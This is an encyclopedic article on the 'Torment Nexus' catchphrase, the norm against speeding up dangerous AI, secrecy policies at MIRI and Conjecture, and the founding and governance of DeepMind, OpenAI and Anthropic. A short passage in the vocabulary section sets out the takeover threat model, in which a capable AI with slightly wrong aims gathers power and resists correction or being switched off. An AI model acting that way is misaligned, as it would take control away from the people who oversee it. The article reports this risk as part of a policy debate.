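# "Don't Build the Torment Nexus": The Norm Against Advancing Dangerous AI, and the Safety Researchers Who Joined AI Labs

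## The phrase "Torment Nexus" and the terms needed to follow the debate

"Don't build the Torment Nexus" is a catchphrase for the folly of turning a fictional nightmare into a real product. It comes from a joke that the American writer Alex Blechman posted on Twitter on 8 November 2021, and critics have since aimed it at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The phrase also bears on a dispute among people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Some of them hold that nobody should help build such systems until someone knows how to make them safe. Others have founded, funded or joined the companies that build them, often reasoning that the systems are coming anyway and that worried people should be involved in their development.

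### The joke and its spread

Blechman's post has two speakers. A science fiction author explains that he invented the Torment Nexus "as a cautionary tale". A tech company then announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus", and credits the "classic sci-fi novel Don't Create The Torment Nexus". The post doesn't need to describe the device, because the joke is that the company has read and admired the book but missed the warning in its title. Blechman posted it about two weeks after Facebook, newly renamed Meta, presented its plans for a "metaverse", a shared virtual world whose name comes from Neal Stephenson's dystopian novel *Snow Crash*. According to Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes, the post drew over 35,000 retweets and 120,800 likes in seven months.

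The phrase soon became a stock reply to technology news. In February 2022 the cinema subscription service MoviePass planned to use phone cameras to check that customers were watching its advertisements, much as in an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, and a Twitter user replied with a screenshot of Blechman's post. That June Netflix announced a real game show based on *Squid Game*, its own drama about the exploitation of desperate people. A tweet pairing the news with the joke got 60,000 likes in less than a day. The Daily Omnivore's *Torment Nexus* (2026) quotes Dais Johnston of the magazine *Inverse*, who defined the phrase as "shorthand for something that backfired in fiction being unironically replicated in reality". People repeating the joke often changed Blechman's "create" to "build".

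In *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023), a talk given in Stuttgart that November, the British novelist Charles Stross argued that science fiction authors are "terrible guides to the future", and that this matters only because a group of billionaires took their cautionary tales at face value. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) highlighted his line about rich readers of 1980s cyberpunk who "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Stross repeated the argument in an essay for *Scientific American*, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They...*, citing Elon Musk's Mars colony, Jeff Bezos's orbital habitats, Peter Thiel's funding of AI and life extension, and the $10 billion that Mark Zuckerberg had spent on the metaverse.

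Only some of that list fits the joke. *Snow Crash* is a dystopia, but the orbital habitats of the 1970s were hopeful proposals, so building one would not mean misreading a warning. The economics writer Noah Smith made a related complaint in *In defense of science fiction*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He granted that readers sometimes take a warning for an invitation. Michael Lewis, for example, wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of bond trading in the 1980s, and fans then asked him how to get into the business. But Smith thought Stross had drifted from this point into a different one. In the essay, Stross objects mostly to the politics he finds in the genre as a whole, its elitism and its faith that technology will solve social problems, and that objection is largely the same whether or not a given novel was a warning.

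Stross also disagrees with AI safety researchers about AI more than the shared joke suggests. Shortly before the talk, politicians and AI executives had met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. In the passage reprinted in the blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), Stross dismissed the summit's "whole panicky agenda" as a product of science fiction. He sees the fear of AI as another story that rich people have taken too literally, while the people in the dispute covered here think the fear is correct.

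### How the phrase reached AI companies

Scott Alexander, whose blog *Astral Codex Ten* is popular among people worried about AI, had applied the phrase to a particular AI company more than a year before Stross spoke. His post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, which was out by September 2022, discussed Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with promises to be especially careful. He wrote that informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already turned to building the Torment Nexus, and he thought it probably would eventually if it hadn't already. Here "Torment Nexus" has become a wry name for dangerously powerful AI, separate from the novel in the original joke.

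A commenter used the phrase the same way under *AGI in sight*, an early 2023 essay about the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Someone had asked readers not to spell out one of the remaining technical obstacles to AGI. The commenter respected the wish to be vague about "the nature of the Torment Nexus", but doubted that discussing the obstacle openly would lead more people to work on it. Though the exchange was small, the commenter was using the phrase about a real choice over whether to keep quiet.

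Other writers applied the joke to the company's employees. On 28 July 2023, Jim Ray published a satirical thread in the voice of an employee looking back on his time at the firm that has just launched the Torment Nexus and released an arch-demon. A MetaFilter post, *I found it interesting and rewarding* (2023), introduced the thread to a wider audience. In *How to not build the Torment Nexus*, Mike Monteiro (2025) responded to a reader, Will Hopkins, who asked how to keep one's soul intact when one's job and healthcare depend on building the Torment Nexus. Neither piece depends on AI to make its point, but an employee who understands the warning and keeps working there is much closer to the AI case than Blechman's oblivious firm is.

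In *The AGI Torment Nexus*, the pseudonymous blogger Axios (2025) cast Eliezer Yudkowsky as the novelist in the original joke. Axios argued that Yudkowsky's decades of warnings that AGI could kill everyone did not slow its development at all. By this account, the warnings made AGI seem possible and urgent, OpenAI set out to build it safely before somebody else built it dangerously, and rivals and eventually governments followed. A blogger's assertion does not establish this causal claim, but the comparison identifies the part of the joke that fits AI best, in which the author's warning gives the builder the idea.

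"Don't build the Torment Nexus" appears in essays and occasional forum comments, sometimes to reproach the AI safety community for having built what it feared. There is no good evidence that people in AI safety use the phrase as the name of a rule they follow. The rule that people worried about AI should not do work that mainly brings dangerous AI closer has no settled name. "The non-acceleration norm", or "the norm" for short, describes it without the sarcasm of "Torment Nexus".

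### Where the joke fits badly

OpenAI once came close to acting like the company in the joke. Rachyl Jones (2024), in *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT...*, reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had named *Her* as his favourite science fiction film. In the 2013 film, a lonely man falls in love with an AI assistant. Altman posted the word "her" in May 2024, as OpenAI introduced a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Time noted that some viewers regard the film as a dystopia about the hollowness of loving a machine that cannot love back. But it can also reasonably be seen as a romance, and the harm it depicts is loneliness. The AI safety dispute concerns a much larger harm, and the founders of the labs were aware of the warning about it.

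In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, each a co-founder of his company, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three had warned of the danger and kept building AI, so their critics have a different complaint from Blechman's. The news site Axios (unrelated to the blogger) reported on an institute that grades AI companies on safety. The institute's researchers acknowledged that leaders at many of the firms had spoken about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), but wrote that this "rhetoric has not yet translated into quantitative safety plans".

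The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) offers a better comparison for such builders. You are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver proposes to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström then compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release OpenAI's next model. Unlike the firm in the joke, the driver understands the danger, but he is wrong to be willing to gamble with other people's lives. A defender of the labs would reply that the benefit could be much larger than five minutes saved. The gamble may be easier to justify if powerful AI cures diseases, or if a more reckless developer is about to build it instead.

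Blechman's joke rules out that reply, because nobody could want a Torment Nexus and no other company in the story is about to finish one first. Most of the argument about working at AI labs is about the possibilities the joke leaves out, that the technology might be worth wanting and that another company might build it first.

### The fear, and the vocabulary of the debate

Engineers do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI model. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will aim at in a situation its training did not cover. *AGI in sight* admits that its authors were unsure what their existing models could really do and expected to be "even more clueless" about larger ones. If such a system became better than people at planning, research, persuasion and breaking into computers, more resources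 would help it achieve its aims, whatever they were, and being switched off would stop it. A very able system with slightly wrong aims would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, and people might not get a second try. A government or a small group could also use the same abilities to design a pathogen or seize control of a country, even if the system's own aims were not at fault. Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Nicholas Carlini recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he first met the idea as a serious proposal only in 2019, and he asks reasonable people to agree first that there is something to worry about and argue afterwards about how much.

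The dispute centres on *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A firm that rents one of their models to summarise hospital records is not a frontier lab.

*Capabilities work* is research, engineering or business work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring powerful systems sooner. Examples include training GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model with over a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as its predecessor, and raising money for the next model. *Safety work* aims mainly to reduce the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. For example, before a model is released, a tester might try to get usable instructions for a biological weapon out of it so that the company can block them.

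Safety work is defined by its aim and capabilities work by its effect, so a single project can be both. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate as better. Safety-minded researchers did much to develop it as a way to make AI systems do what people actually want. It also made language models far more pleasant and useful to talk to, and OpenAI relied on it for ChatGPT. That gain in usefulness is a *capability externality*, the extra capability that safety work produces as a side effect. Whether such side effects outweigh the safety gained is a factual question, and much of the case for or against taking a safety job at a lab depends on the answer.

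*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had refused it. Suppose an engineer turns down a job at a frontier lab, and the lab fills it three months later with somebody equally good. The lab loses only three months of one engineer's work, rather than the years she would have spent there. It loses more if the replacement is less skilled, and the world may also be a little less safe if he is less careful. The same reasoning applies to jobs that people take to improve safety. Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a large grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. How much good he does there depends on whom Anthropic would otherwise have hired and what he would otherwise have done.

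*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to move faster and take more risk because rivals might get there first. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within ten weeks, Google had announced a competing chatbot and Microsoft had put one into its search engine. The pressure does not depend on bad motives. *AGI in sight* says of the companies involved, "Regardless of why people are doing it, they are racing for AGI." Some people conclude that every additional strong competitor makes the race worse, however cautious its founders are. Alexander draws the opposite lesson, which AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises. If the safety community tries to slow AI down, on this view, it will mostly slow the United States, and developers elsewhere will pull ahead.

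## The norm against speeding up dangerous AI

The non-acceleration norm covers at least four rules, and people who endorse it often have only one or two of them in mind. One is not to publish results that would help others build dangerous AI. Another is not to do capabilities research. A stricter rule is not to work for a company that does such research, even in an unrelated job. A fourth is not to found or fund such a company.

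Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. This is probably not capabilities work, so he can follow the rule against capabilities research, but he has plainly broken the rule against working for a company that does it. A critic who objects to his move needs a reason to think that employees strengthen a company beyond their own projects. Carlsmith gives one in a footnote, where he writes that, to a first approximation, an employee should expect to add to whatever the institution is already doing. He thinks the right kind of work inside the institution can outweigh this.

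### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky, one of the norm's best-known advocates, once tried to build the kind of AI he now warns about. He and Nate Soares recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to create a machine superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. His organisation was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He realised in 2001 that such a machine would not necessarily be friendly to people, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard.

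In an earlier account, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) put the turning point in late 2002. He concluded that the designs he had proposed in 1997, so far as they were coherent, would have killed everyone. He had never been close to running such a program, but he refused to take comfort in that because he had fully intended to. He decided that only refusing to go any further until he was certain it was safe could have saved him. He thought other AGI researchers should stop too, though he admitted that this was a lot to ask in a field where anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost standing.

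Yudkowsky thought that even the most careful project in the world could make a mistake that kills everybody, because being more careful than other developers doesn't make a project safe. The usual reply is that a developer who pauses for safety will lose to others who don't care about it. Yudkowsky had once given this reply himself. He suspected that the people who gave it could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but that the possibility of making a fatal mistake themselves never seemed quite real to them.

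Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. He expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably not be first to AGI. He also thought that people working on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter said there was no point in getting there faster unless you knew that your plan led somewhere good. That is a fair answer to Legg's worry about coming first, but it doesn't address his point about concrete designs. The same commenter partly conceded that point, allowing that people might study how to build AGI to learn, provided they never set out to build one.

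### Differential technological development

By then the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a more general principle, *differential technological development*, in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). The idea is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, since many independent powers could develop it and nobody could watch them all. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies. The ozone layer, for example, can still recover if a few factories go on making chemicals that damage it. But a self-replicating weapon would need to escape only once. Even if nobody can stop a technology for good, people may be able to influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom wanted vaccines and antiviral drugs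 to come before new biological weapons, and defences against tiny self-copying machines to come before the machines themselves. According to *Differential progress*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, he offered the principle as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to promote and called getting it early "desirable". He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against other threats. He thought having advanced nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. So the principle in its original form did not support a norm against speeding up AI, and if anything it favoured speeding AI up.

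People who use the principle to argue against AI acceleration treat safety research as the protective technology and capabilities research as the dangerous one. They judge a project by how much it advances each. A project that brings safety forward by a year and capabilities by a week looks good by this test, even though someone with a strict rule against publishing anything useful to AI developers would have to withhold its results.

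### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI adopted something close to the strict rule. In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. The policy, which he called "nondisclosed-by-default", applied only to MIRI's own research.

MIRI's researchers were trying to resolve basic confusions about ideas such as "optimization", so that later developers could think clearly about making AI safe. Soares could not tell whether clearer ideas would also help people build more powerful AI, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. It doesn't make the calculation faster, and an AI safety result of that kind would be fine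 to publish. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats on its own, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI years later in a way that nobody had foreseen. Soares found both outcomes plausible and concluded that MIRI should wait before releasing results, possibly for a very long time.

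More immediately, Soares also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research overall. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas might help someone build dangerous AI. They reported thinking more freely on closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

Soares argued that outsiders would lose little from the policy because practising AI researchers had no use for MIRI's current results, but this also meant that publishing them carried little danger in the short run. The policy makes sense mainly as a precaution against the distant uses of an idea, and Soares accepted that this precaution was less valuable if AGI was close. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already nearly enough for AGI, MIRI's theories would hardly have time to contribute. Deep learning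 has since advanced very quickly without them, so the danger MIRI was guarding against looks smaller now than it did in 2018.

Conjecture, a company doing *alignment* research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), had more practical secrets to keep. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered *infohazards*, meaning information that would bring AGI sooner if it spread. The obvious examples were code or techniques for training neural networks faster. Staff also had to avoid revealing even that Conjecture was interested in a technique someone else had already published, since the company's interest might draw attention to it.

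Conjecture classed each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only particular groups about a private one. Any project that might conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret. Conjecture justified these restrictions with a calculation. If 30 people know every secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping them all, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, and leaks among colleagues are not entirely independent, but it explains why the company didn't trust everyone on the staff with every secret.

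Conjecture asked employees to sign nondisclosure agreements and promised to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders. With other organisations, it relied mostly on reputation, which it thought mattered enough in so small a field. The members of a private project could publish it only if they all agreed and then persuaded a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, among others, as one of these outsiders.

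The company assumed that some employees would find ways to make AI more capable while studying alignment, and it did not promise to avoid dangerous discoveries. A researcher could find a faster way to train a network, use it and tell nobody outside the company. She would be following the rule against publishing but coming close to breaking the one against capabilities research.

Secrecy also hinders safety research, as both organisations knew. Soares expected MIRI to find it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved money. Other alignment researchers would be unable to use its ideas. Conjecture estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only if people share them. It argued that organisations with similar policies could talk to each other more openly, because each would know what the other was allowed to repeat. In defence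 of secrecy, Soares pointed to the freer thinking he had seen on the retreats.

Neither answer is easy to check. MIRI had its researchers' impressions, but it did not compare what they produced in secret with what they would have produced in public. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison either, because they can't see the secret work.

### From holding back to slowing AI down

Up to this point, the norm mostly concerned what people worried about AI did themselves. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which AI Impacts published on 22 December 2022, Katja Grace wanted them to consider trying to influence what others did too. She observed that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was already a popular idea among people who feared extinction from AI, but proposals to slow AI down on purpose met with little interest. She found this strange because the same people had been willing to try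 to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed persuading others not to build a bad one as unrealistic.

Grace's list of options began with the familiar one, not devoting your life or millions of dollars to AI progress. It also included persuading researchers, funders and hardware makers to stop, and paying or publicly criticizing those who were not persuaded. Governments could restrict the supply of computing power. Laboratories could publish less of the research that helped their rivals, though only people who had already broken the rule against working at a lab could do this. Grace did not insist on any of these options. She tentatively guessed that some efforts to slow AI would be good, and she mainly wanted people to stop ruling them out without thinking.

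Many people did rule them out because they thought valuable technologies were unstoppable. Grace replied that societies hold back from valuable technologies all the time. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone has tried to clone a human being, even though no worldwide agreement forbids it. Her examples also include nuclear weapons, which are less encouraging because nine countries have them.

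Alexander raised the harder objection that if the people who are worried hold back, others will pull ahead. Grace answered with a simple game between two developers. Each has ten units of value, and building uses up one unit. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other side has. She then added a chance that building by either side destroys everything both sides own. If you are one of the developers, your payoffs are as follows.

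| Chance that building destroys everything | If your rival holds back | If your rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | build: +9; hold back: 0 | build: −1; hold back: −10 |
| 50% | build: −1; hold back: 0 | build: −6; hold back: −10 |
| 100% | build: −11; hold back: 0 | build: −11; hold back: −10 |

With no chance of destruction, this is an ordinary arms race, and you should build regardless of what your rival does. If destruction is certain, you should never build. By the same arithmetic, you should always build when the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. In between, such as at 50%, you should build only if your rival does.

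Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and that extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of building. Making extinction worse gives you a stronger reason not to build first, but no stronger reason to hold back once your rival is building, because in this game the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. The norm therefore needs a further claim, either that your restraint makes your rival's more likely or that a second builder makes the outcome more dangerous, for instance by forcing both to hurry.

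A more detailed model of Grace's suggests another reason to hold back. In one example, a developer that puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but its rival gets half the benefit of its safety work. The developer still does best by putting everything into safety, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the 50% chance the developer would otherwise have of winning with an unsafe system. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research.

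Yudkowsky took the objection about rivals seriously. Grace quotes him as saying earlier in 2022 that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thought a delay of a year or two could still be well worth having, because safety research would continue in the meantime and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus was spreading.

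But if a few careful companies can gain only a year by stopping, asking individuals to stay out of AI labs will not be enough. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares address governments and the public as well as researchers, and call for an international ban on building superintelligence. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a careful company is no better than a careless one, and a researcher who resigns has not removed the danger unless the other builders stop too. Calling for a ban was a large change for MIRI, which Yudkowsky and Soares say had little involvement in policy for its first two decades.

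### How far people followed the norm

There is no good survey of how many people in AI safety accepted any of the four rules. Grace called the general idea popular, but she was reporting her own experience and warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community. She also agreed with Scott Alexander that many people worried about AI had gone into capabilities work, and that some were running the companies. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, describes Bostrom's principle as widely discussed but "within a limited community".

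The rule about publishing was the easiest to enforce, because an organisation could write it into its contracts. It was also the easiest for a frontier lab to accept, because a lab can be careful about what it publishes while training ever more powerful models. Anthropic, for example, has described weighing the safety benefit of each publication against the risk of speeding up AI.

Nobody had comparable power over where people worked or what they founded. Many of the people who might have expressed disapproval had friends at the labs. Grace reports a common worry that campaigning to slow AI would betray those friends and make the safety community lose its influence over them. Funders could have enforced the norm by refusing to support frontier labs or the people who joined them. Instead, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The careers charity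 80,000 Hours has listed safety jobs at frontier labs on its job board, and it offers readers a rule of thumb for deciding whether to take such jobs, rather than ruling them out.

Some people who followed the norm strictly may have overdone it. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been "overly purist" about the chance that safety work might speed up capabilities, though he grants that there are arguments on both sides. MIRI is a good example. Its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements included no practical engineering, but its researchers tried "paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous before releasing it, according to a passage Soares quotes from Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board.

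The worry was reasonable in at least some cases. RLHF was safety research that also advanced capabilities substantially, and how often other safety research does the same is an empirical question. Carlsmith himself says that Anthropic's researchers "played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities", and gives Dario Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example.

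## How fear of AI helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all broke the rule against founding a company that does capabilities research. At each company, some founders gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting it. They also set up safeguards, such as an ethics board or a nonprofit parent, hoping to keep a powerful technology under the control of careful people. Several of those safeguards later lapsed or weakened.

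### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Of the three, Legg worried most openly about the dangers. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel asked him how AI compared with other threats to humanity. Legg called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. When Kruel asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

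He still defended working on AGI, arguing much as he had to Yudkowsky in 2008 that abstract analysis of its safety would probably be "very shaky" until researchers had something concrete to study. He was also wary of raising the alarm. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but that once mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

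DeepMind raised its first money through people connected to the Singularity Institute. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture he gave there was a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel. It also reports that Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. Hassabis refused to speak to the magazine, and most of its 25 sources stayed anonymous. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear of AI. At the 2009 summit, he said his biggest worry was that the Singularity, the arrival of machines smarter than people, would take too long.

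Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in DeepMind out of fear of AI, and also sat on its board. He had come across Yudkowsky's essays while still at Skype. The two men talked for four hours in March 2009, as Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* recounts, and Tallinn came away convinced that he had to do something about AI. He has since pointed out that he did not invest in DeepMind's first round. His fund joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

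Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". If a worried investor buys a share in an AI company, an indifferent one can't buy the same share, and the worried investor gets to talk to the company's leaders. *Pausing the AI Revolution*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Tallinn, adds that he backed some teams because he thought they were the most likely to make AI safe, and others because he feared they would take too much risk and wanted a say in their decisions. A 1% stake displaces very little money, so the case for investing in DeepMind rested mostly on access to its leaders.

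According to the LessWrong post *Book review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, DeepMind sold itself to Google because the limits on its funding had become increasingly uncomfortable. Google paid $600 million in January 2014, according to *1843* magazine. As part of the deal, Google promised DeepMind's founders that it would set up an ethics board to oversee their technology and would not use that technology for military or intelligence purposes.

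The ethics board achieved little. Neither company published a list of the board's members. Later press accounts describe a single meeting in 2015, which Elon Musk attended a few months before he helped to found a competitor, OpenAI. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, and Google refused in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. On military work, Google adopted a narrower company-wide ban in 2018, covering weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It dropped that ban in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

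Tallinn recalls that Hassabis also had an informal plan for DeepMind to build up a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the lead to make the technology safe. In an April 2026 interview for Steve Hsu's podcast, Tallinn said that this stopped being workable after OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Researchers and ideas moved between the companies so freely that none of them got far ahead, and a company that slowed down would drop out of the race. By August 2026 Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman.

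### OpenAI

Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than google to do it first". Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public.

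Google already owned DeepMind, and Fortune (2020) describes OpenAI as "a kind of counterweight" to both. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who had founded OpenAI with Altman and Musk, wrote privately to Musk that its goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis could create one. They were also afraid that Musk could, if he got as much control over OpenAI as he was asking for.

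OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. The nonprofit form was the main safeguard, since it left no shareholders to push for profit. Openness was another, since no single company could keep AGI to itself if OpenAI shared its results widely. But in January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the other founders that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed.

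OpenAI set the most unusual condition in the charter it published in April 2018. It was worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. The details were left to case-by-case agreements, but the charter gave a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

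This promise directly addresses race dynamics, and keeping it would require a large sacrifice from OpenAI. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI, and it has never publicly said that any project met the test. In early 2023, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman told an interviewer that he wanted several AGIs in the world so that nobody would become too powerful, and that competition was good "at least until we get to AGI". That doesn't quite contradict the charter, which applies only when a rival is close to AGI. OpenAI could therefore race for years without breaking its promise, and then have to stop competing when winning would be most valuable.

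The nonprofit safeguard weakened in stages. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a further restructuring that left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the business. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* puts the foundation's value at roughly $130 billion, much of it on paper. The foundation is still responsible for holding the company to its mission, but Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

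### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from the inside with a $30 million grant, which it announced in March 2017 and would pay over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director.

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support for the whole organisation, most of whose work was then on advancing the state of the art. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the funder wanted close involvement with any company that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. Such a company could make safety research respectable, offer careers in it, and shape policy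 if transformative AI seemed near. Open Philanthropy thought its money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. If it did, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would fairly likely be "extraordinarily important", with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good prediction in 2017, when OpenAI had no product. In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy didn't weigh the possibility that general support for an AI company would bring dangerous AI sooner, but it did list questions for a review after three years, including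 whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force.

Near the bottom of the page, Open Philanthropy also disclosed conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy based its judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It doesn't say which advisers it relied on, and the judgement was reasonable on the public evidence, but readers can't treat it as an outside opinion when two of the advisers worked for OpenAI.

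It's debatable how much the grant mattered. Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources, but most of the $1 billion in pledges never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the second figure includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of what the nonprofit raised. Still, OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the grant, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant.

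The value of the board seat is even harder to measure. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant recalled that Altman had been relaxed about the arrangement and would have loved to have Open Philanthropy involved, but didn't need the money badly enough to sell a seat for it. Another said that Karnofsky had been "holding space" for safety and governance concerns, and that it was hard to show what any single director had changed. Forum users posted these memories years later, and no board minutes are public to check them against. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who joined the board that year, was among the directors who briefly removed Altman in 2023.

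### Anthropic

The competitor was Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. People familiar with the split told Semafor that the group left partly because they did not believe OpenAI was focused enough on safety. Dario Amodei gave a more general reason in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trusted and pursue your own. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the cause. The two explanations are broadly compatible, but the first comes from anonymous sources and the second from the head of a rival company looking back.

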